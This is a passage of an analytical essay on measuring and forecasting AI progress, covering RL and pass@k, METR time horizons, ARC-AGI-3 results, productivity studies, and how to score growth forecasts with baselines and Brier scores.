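Scores can also rise faster than general ability even when every question is sound, the answers are secret and nobody cheats. RL works best on tasks that a program can score, and benchmark designers prefer such tasks too. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. Companies therefore train their models most heavily on the kind of work that benchmarks test.

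The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Beren Millidge, who thinks readers of benchmark results should picture "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and example answers for exactly the skills being tested. He compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Companies now collect examples of the specialists' reasoning and train a model to imitate them.

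Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the essay, takes this spending as a sign that models generalise poorly. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, so if models learned like people, companies would not have to teach them Excel or PowerPoint separately. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher missed the difficulty, which is that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and a job involves a hundred small tasks like this, many of which change from day to day.

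Patel's inference isn't conclusive, because teaching a model to use a common tool once is more efficient than having it learn the tool again for every customer. He accepts this for web browsers and similar tools, but thinks most jobs depend largely on knowledge specific to one company.

He also claims that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the pessimists do. Revenue, his own measure of usefulness, only partly supports this. In late 2025 AI companies earned a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars that office workers are paid each year, so their usefulness was indeed low. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, close to the yearly growth in METR's original time-horizon trend. Revenue can also rise because more people try the product, so it doesn't show how fast the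 models themselves became more useful.

### General methods and general systems

Brundage drew a distinction in the years of the Atari records that helps explain Patel's worry. He thought researchers had mostly demonstrated general methods for building narrow systems, which was different from building general systems. DeepMind's Atari method was general, since one algorithm learned dozens of games, but each game needed its own network, so the median score over 57 games summarizes the results of 57 separate networks.

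A rising median score therefore showed that the method was getting better at producing specialists. A general system would be a single network that played all 57 games and learned new ones faster by using what it had learned from the others. Researchers call this transfer learning, and Brundage did not think that better specialists implied much progress towards it.

In January 2017, Brundage gave a 70% chance that researchers would achieve something "really impressive" in transfer learning that year. He would accept as evidence a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a keynote talk at a major conference, wide press coverage, or the agreement of seven out of ten experts. For Atari, he forecast ranges of scores because he could extrapolate from earlier results. He had no similar series of measurements for transfer learning, so he could only forecast whether people would find the work impressive.

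The distinction is less clear for language models, because pre-training gives one network some ability in mathematics, programming, translation and many other areas, which no Atari agent had. It is unclear whether RL training on mathematics, code and spreadsheets then builds a broader problem-solving skill or adds many separate skills to the same network. Either would raise scores on tests of those subjects. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train a model on one kind of task and measure the change on another kind that was absent from the training. The published scores of commercial models can't show which is happening, because companies train on many kinds of task at once.

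### New abilities or more reliable ones

A narrower version of the question is whether RL teaches a model anything new even within mathematics and code. Yue and colleagues examined this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

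pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems before RL. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it would solve about 99 of them, for a pass@100 of about 99%. If RL raises the chance to 90% on 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, pass@1 rises to 54% and pass@100 falls to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems than before.

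Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and RL algorithms, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. The original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what RL can achieve. Distillation did not have this limit, since a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one.

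If they are right, the gains from RL must follow an S-curve. RL could raise a model's first-attempt success rate towards what the original model achieves in many attempts, but further progress would then require better pre-training or a better teacher. Shen and colleagues' chess models mostly fit this pattern, though RL sometimes taught them correct moves they had almost never chosen before.

The result has some weaknesses as evidence of a hard limit. Given hundreds of attempts, the base model may reach the correct number through faulty reasoning and so look better than it is. The training method also matters. A model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, so ordinary RL tends to strengthen what already works some of the time. A curriculum may get around this by starting with problems the model can sometimes solve and making them harder as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement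 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that RL with a curriculum can take a model past the base model's limit.

The distinction between reliability and ability is also less clear on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it can now usually complete a task that it nearly always failed before. RL could therefore lengthen time horizons considerably just by making existing skills more reliable. This would be real progress on long tasks, but it wouldn't show whether the model could do anything outside the areas where it had practised.

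### What different benchmarks have in common

The best-known argument that benchmark scores reflect something general is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks test different skills. The ECI depends on this correlation because it summarizes each model's results on 41 benchmarks in a single number. If abilities in mathematics, programming and general knowledge were mostly unrelated, one number could not predict the scores.

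Psychologists use the same kind of reasoning about human intelligence when they apply latent factor models, which explain many test results by a few hidden abilities. Kearns applied such a model to results from a public leaderboard of language models and found one dominant factor behind the scores on many different tasks. But this factor appeared to reflect model size, measured by number of weights, with larger models doing better at nearly everything.

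A correlation that comes from a shared cause is weak evidence of transfer. Among children of different ages, those with bigger feet read better because both feet and reading skill grow with age, but teaching a child to read doesn't make their feet grow. Similarly, mathematics and translation scores may rise together because larger models are better at both, and more practice in mathematics might do nothing for translation.

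To separate the two, Kearns built a model in which size influences a set of abilities, which then influence the scores, allowing for some test error. This removed the dominant factor. The model also predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than a method based on size and benchmark scores alone. This gives some support to the view that benchmarks measure something real, since chance errors and memorised answers on one test should not help to predict another. It also suggests that they measure several abilities rather than one.

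Size alone probably doesn't explain the recent rise in the ECI. The index has grown faster since reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho noted that capabilities had improved over a year in which training compute had not grown much. Another possible shared cause is the purchase of training data. If the leading companies buy data for every skill that customers want or benchmarks test, all the scores will rise together even if no skill helps any other. The ECI would then summarize the tested skills accurately, but forecasters could infer little about untested skills from its growth rate.

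### Progress on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 addresses this weakness more directly, because its games are designed to be new to the player. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. The Atari agents, by contrast, needed millions of frames for every new game and often did worse when researchers made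 a familiar game easier.

In its notes, which give some idea of how it managed, Astra wrote down the rules it had inferred and invented a compact shorthand for object positions and its plans. A reader commenting on Patel's essay had suggested that training in enough different environments might produce agents like this, which can work out a new situation as they go by keeping notes. Patel had argued that companies' need to teach each skill separately showed how far they were from building such a learner. Astra's results count against the strong form of his argument, at least for small, self-contained problems.

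They don't refute it for work in general. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize calls the benchmark's scope tightly bounded and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The action count also excludes Astra's training, which may have included many other puzzle games. Unlike Astra, the human testers had nowhere to write notes.

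The speed of the rise is even harder to interpret. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they grasp how it works, to play about as efficiently as people. A small improvement in a model can therefore raise its score on a single game from almost zero to a high value. If most of the games are about equally difficult, their scores will jump at around the same time, and the average will rise sharply even if the underlying ability grows steadily. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is good evidence that models became better at learning unfamiliar games, but it doesn't measure how many times better they became. A series that goes from near zero to near the maximum within six months is also too short to reveal a doubling time.

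### Time horizons outside software

Time horizons might be a better way to compare growth across different kinds of work because they have no maximum, but they make sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian call this predictiveness and find that it is strong for METR's software tasks as a whole.

The relation between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it can be weak for other kinds of tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, when METR's Kwa and Cheng extended the analysis to other sets of tasks in 2025, they found little relation for questions about videos. They doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure for those questions. Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that human time was also a poor predictor of success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

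In METR's formula, the horizon doubles each time a model's ability α rises by β, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.7, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on software tasks, a gain of 0.7 in α doubles the horizon once. If task length hardly affected success and β were only 0.1, the same gain would double the horizon seven times, making it 128 times as long, even though the model's odds of success on each task would have improved equally in both cases. A very short doubling time can therefore result from a weak relation between task length and difficulty, and a small error in β would then change it greatly.

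Nguyen and Fithian add that progress can still be measured when predictiveness is weak. Researchers can place tasks and models on a common scale of difficulty and ability, as the ECI does, but they can't convert that scale into hours. Ability at many kinds of office work may therefore be rising steadily, but researchers can't properly describe that rise as an exponential in task length. Nor can they definitively infer its speed from the software trend.

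### Evidence from actual work

Studies of people at work avoid many of these problems because they measure what people produce with AI instead of how it performs on a test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

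Part of the explanation may be that writing code is only one step towards a finished product. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it with users, and these steps may not have become much faster. Programmers may also use AI for small changes that were not worth the effort before. Either way, the amount of code overstates the growth in finished software. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a release can be a major new program or a trivial update.

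Such a study measures an effect at one time, but a growth rate requires at least two comparable measurements. AI that raises releases by 30% this year might raise them by 35% or 60% next year. The figures do show that a large gain in an intermediate product can lead to only a small gain in the final one. To predict economic output from time horizons or lines of code, a forecaster would need to know how the difference between these gains changes as models improve.

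OpenAI's data on its own research tasks come closer to a time series of real work. Ramez Naam reads them as showing little or no growth in the horizon during 2026, although OpenAI's estimates of its agents' success rates rose considerably between March and October. The two findings may be compatible, because Naam defines the horizon as the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. In October, the agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which implies an 80% horizon of around 40 minutes in Hilton's model. Naam's measure therefore depends mainly on short tasks, and agents could have improved on long ones without changing it much.

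Success rates on real tasks are also harder to interpret than scores on a fixed benchmark, because the tasks change. As agents get better, researchers are likely to trust them with harder work, even if it would take a person the same number of hours. Success rates could then stay flat while the agents improved. They could also rise without any improvement in the agents, if staff learn which tasks to keep for themselves. To find the growth rate, OpenAI would have to save a sample of its research tasks and give the same ones to each new model.

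## How to test and score a growth forecast

Giving each new model the same research tasks would show how fast agents improve. Testing a forecast of that improvement also requires writing the forecast down before the results come in, precisely enough that a stranger could later judge whether it came true.

### Writing the forecast down

Even good growth forecasts are often hard to score. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the test suite that METR introduced in January 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. This forecast gives a period and a cause, but no threshold for what counts as a slowdown, and companies don't publish RL's share of their compute. If growth fell to eightfold for six months and then recovered, a supporter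 and a critic could both claim to be right.

A forecast that others can score needs a number, a date and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that the longest 50% time horizon METR has reported by the end of 2027 will be less than five times the longest it had reported by the end of 2026. The forecaster also has to say which tasks count, because METR revises its task suite, and which inputs may grow. Whether Brundage's Atari forecast for 2017 came true depended on which inputs were allowed to grow. Anyone whose forecast assumes that training compute will grow fivefold each year should state that assumption and agree in advance to withdraw the forecast unscored if that growth stops.

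The method of analysis also needs to be set in advance. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways from the same test runs.

| Method | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

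About 15% of the suite is public, and Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few long public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The adjustment for errors in the human times is very uncertain. METR added more random errors to those times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to times without errors.

The standard method can also lower a model's horizon when the model does better on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. A forecaster who chose among these methods after seeing the results could find support for almost any growth rate.

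A 70% forecast can also fail even if its reasoning was sound, so the forecaster should write down which results would change their mind. For instance, if horizons kept growing tenfold per year even after RL had taken up a large share of compute, that would cast serious doubt on the essay's explanation for the fast growth.

Several misses in the same direction are also a warning. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did significantly better than its author had expected. Those two results alone were weak evidence, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 beat his raised expectations too. If forecasts are true medians, results exceed them half the time, and three independent results in a row do so one time in eight. Results from models released within a few months of each other are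 not independent, so the real chance is higher.

### How errors grow with distance

A growth forecast deserves credit only if it is more accurate than simple baselines: no change, linear growth, exponential growth and an S-curve. Using its data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But fitting known data is easier than predicting new data. A harder test is to fit each curve to the early part of the data and then, without adjusting the curve, compare its predictions with the rest.

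Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the drift, the average change per year, and n_t is a random shock whose typical size is K. In an ordinary trend line, a bad year is a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk, it changes the starting point for every later year. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond therefore started from the latest cost and added τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

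(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which adds to the forecast error every year. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K from few data points. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Past yearly changes used | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
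|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Suppose a typical year's growth in time horizons differed from the average by a factor of 1.5. A five-year forecast based on five yearly changes would then typically be wrong by a factor of about 6. With 16 yearly changes, the factor would be about 3.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with distance as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. Using longer records, up to the 16 years they could test properly, reduced the errors roughly as expected. At the longest distances, progress was slightly slower than the trends predicted.

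Their forecast for solar panel prices is an example of an exponential forecast that states its uncertainty. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, based on 33 yearly changes. Their central forecast was that prices would keep falling at this rate, but they gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

AI progress is harder to forecast. METR's record is much shorter, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also varied more from year to year. The latest value may also be wrong by a factor of two, so a line fitted through several models' results may be a better starting point.

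Forecasting from an input such as compute instead of time may not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time trends with forecasts in which costs fall as cumulative production rises. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. The two methods are nearly equivalent as long as production grows steadily, so a forecast from compute would be most useful if compute growth changed.

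### One forecast worked through

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and METR estimated its horizon at 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. If the horizon grows exponentially and doubles every T days, Opus 4.6 should have a horizon of 320·2^(73/T) minutes. The table shows this prediction for two of METR's doubling times, one measured since 2019 and the other since 2024, alongside the simple rival forecasts.

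| Rule | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| S-curve, with the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues | at most about 5.2 hours |
| No change | 5.3 hours |
| Linear, at the rate from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 6.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.9 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9.4 hours |

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Aigazine. Every rule's forecast was too low, and the 89-day doubling came closest. But the interval includes both exponential forecasts and the linear one, and the other two are just below it.

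The forecasts are also no more certain than the 320 minutes they start from. If the true value was 729 minutes, the top of METR's interval, even the slow doubling would have given a forecast of 15.7 hours for Opus 4.6, above METR's result.

METR's correction in March 2026 lowered the result to about 12 hours. That figure and both exponential forecasts lie within Opus 4.5's own interval of 2.8 to 12.2 hours. This comparison understates the change because the 320-minute figure predates the correction. Both models also attempted the same tasks, so some of their errors cancel out. Opus 4.6 was almost certainly better, but one result could not show which doubling time was right.

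In a rough calculation that assumes the errors of the two original estimates were independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, 14.5 hours is only about 1.3 times as likely under the 89-day doubling as under the 196-day one. Someone who had thought both equally likely should have raised the probability of the faster rate from 50% to about 57%. One of the main time-horizon researchers complains in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

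Waiting longer makes the test stronger because the two exponential forecasts differ by a factor of two after about five months and by a factor of four after eleven. By 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the forecasts were 14.5 and 48 hours. Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours is much closer to the faster forecast, but that figure is second-hand and would not settle a bet that specified METR's January 2026 suite.

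### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score for a set of questions is the average.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey by AI Digest, an online publication, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Some questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no score because OpenAI dropped the category. The squared errors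 for the other three are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average is 0.26. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time, even though the median forecaster gave the correct outcome more than a 50% chance on two of the three questions. Three questions about one company are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is q, a forecaster who says p will on average score

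(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control the second part, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating confidence in either direction therefore worsens the expected score.

A forecaster can give the probability that a quantity such as the time horizon will exceed each of several thresholds, say 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours, and average the four scores. Spacing the thresholds by equal factors suits a quantity whose uncertainty is multiplicative. Simple forecasts can be scored the same way for comparison. If an exponential trend with a reasonable margin of error scores 0.20 and an expert scores 0.15, the expert's error is a quarter lower.

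### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Survey respondents also gave numerical forecasts. The last column below shows how far each forecast missed, as a ratio. For tests scored in percent, the ratio is between odds of success.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03, too low |
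| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.03, too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7, too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8, too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8, too low |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9, too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 3.2, too high |

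Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. The ratios make that contrast less clear. The miss on revenue was about as large as the miss on OSWorld and smaller than the miss on Cybench, though odds and dollars are not strictly comparable. Forecasters underestimated how much AI companies would earn and overestimated how much the public would worry.

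Some of the errors came from how the questions were set up. The starting figure for revenue used OpenAI's numbers from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even from the newer figure, that would have given only up to $19 billion, far below the result, because revenue grew almost fivefold. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% may have been unreachable without cheating, given the faulty problems that OpenAI later found.

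Determining the results also required judgement. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. Some people had forecast RE-Bench scores above the test's theoretical maximum of about 1.8, a mistake that a quick check would have prevented.

The respondents were not typical of the public, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. This half tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it to happen later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI also warns against inferring someone's benchmark forecasts from their forecast of when machines will replace workers, or the reverse, because a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when that will happen.

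### Panels, scenarios and trends

Forecasters outside the AI safety community have more often been too cautious about test scores. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, so the Brier scores were 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, close to the worst possible score of 1.

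The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel made a similar error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming-contest problems. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Nobody can yet score the panel's longer-range forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. The report defines it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Benchmark forecasts that were too low give some reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but don't prove it, because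 high benchmark scores may not show that AI can do whole occupations.

The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In its latest grading, the group finds that events have moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it includes and how it combines them. At 75%, a year of real progress matches nine months in the scenario. The group's largest numerical error was again about the public, which paid much less attention to AI than the group had assumed. The group also concedes that China has not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

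A detailed scenario is easier to check than a vague one, but summarizing the results as a single speed leaves out a lot. The group grades its own forecast, has removed older predictions from the calculation, and has lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers when the scenario began. An outside grader using a list of predictions fixed in advance would produce stronger evidence.

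Even a trend fitted to several years of data can give a poor forecast. The Think Fast project measured the length of task that models can solve without writing out their reasoning. From data for 2019 to April 2026, it predicted that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months of the last data, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all of their tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

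In these examples, forecasters have usually underestimated test scores. In their forecasts about the wider world, they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation has a more basic weakness. It often works well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but it is of little use for tasks on which AI scores close to zero. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks, so people who only extend current trends will underestimate it.

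His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. It omits question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, all of which were prominent by 2025. Anyone extending the table's trends would have predicted only better versions of 2016 systems.

Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that automation would cut their costs by about 15%. That amounts to savings of about 15% on 4.6% of tasks, or less than 1% of output. Erdil calls this estimate reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but he expects the AI of the 2030s to do many things that language models cannot.

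Erdil's alternative estimate starts from the human brain. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person has used about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs had already passed that number, so he thinks AI still lacks a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to produce one, and AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes they are equally likely to succeed at any power of ten in between. He expects their total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten and give them a 16–20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves about a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true figure should be higher, since developers can make up for a worse method with more computation.

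The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If researchers search much more efficiently than evolution and would need at most 10³⁵ operations, the same reasoning gives 33–60% before any discount. The forecast is also hard to score. If human-level AI does not arrive by 2030, a forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 1% will get 0.0001. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, even though the first forecast was ten times as high.

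Recent results support part of Erdil's argument. Models scored near zero on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 before their scores jumped, and no trend through those early scores could have predicted when the jump would come. But the Think Fast forecast failed on tasks that models could already do, where Erdil expects extrapolation to work better.

His idea is easier to test on many small questions. Forecasters could list a hundred tasks on which the best model now succeeds less than 1% of the time and estimate the probability that some model will reach 50% on each within a year. If people who extend trends and people who reason from the difficulty of the tasks both answered these questions, comparing their Brier scores after a year would show which approach had worked better.
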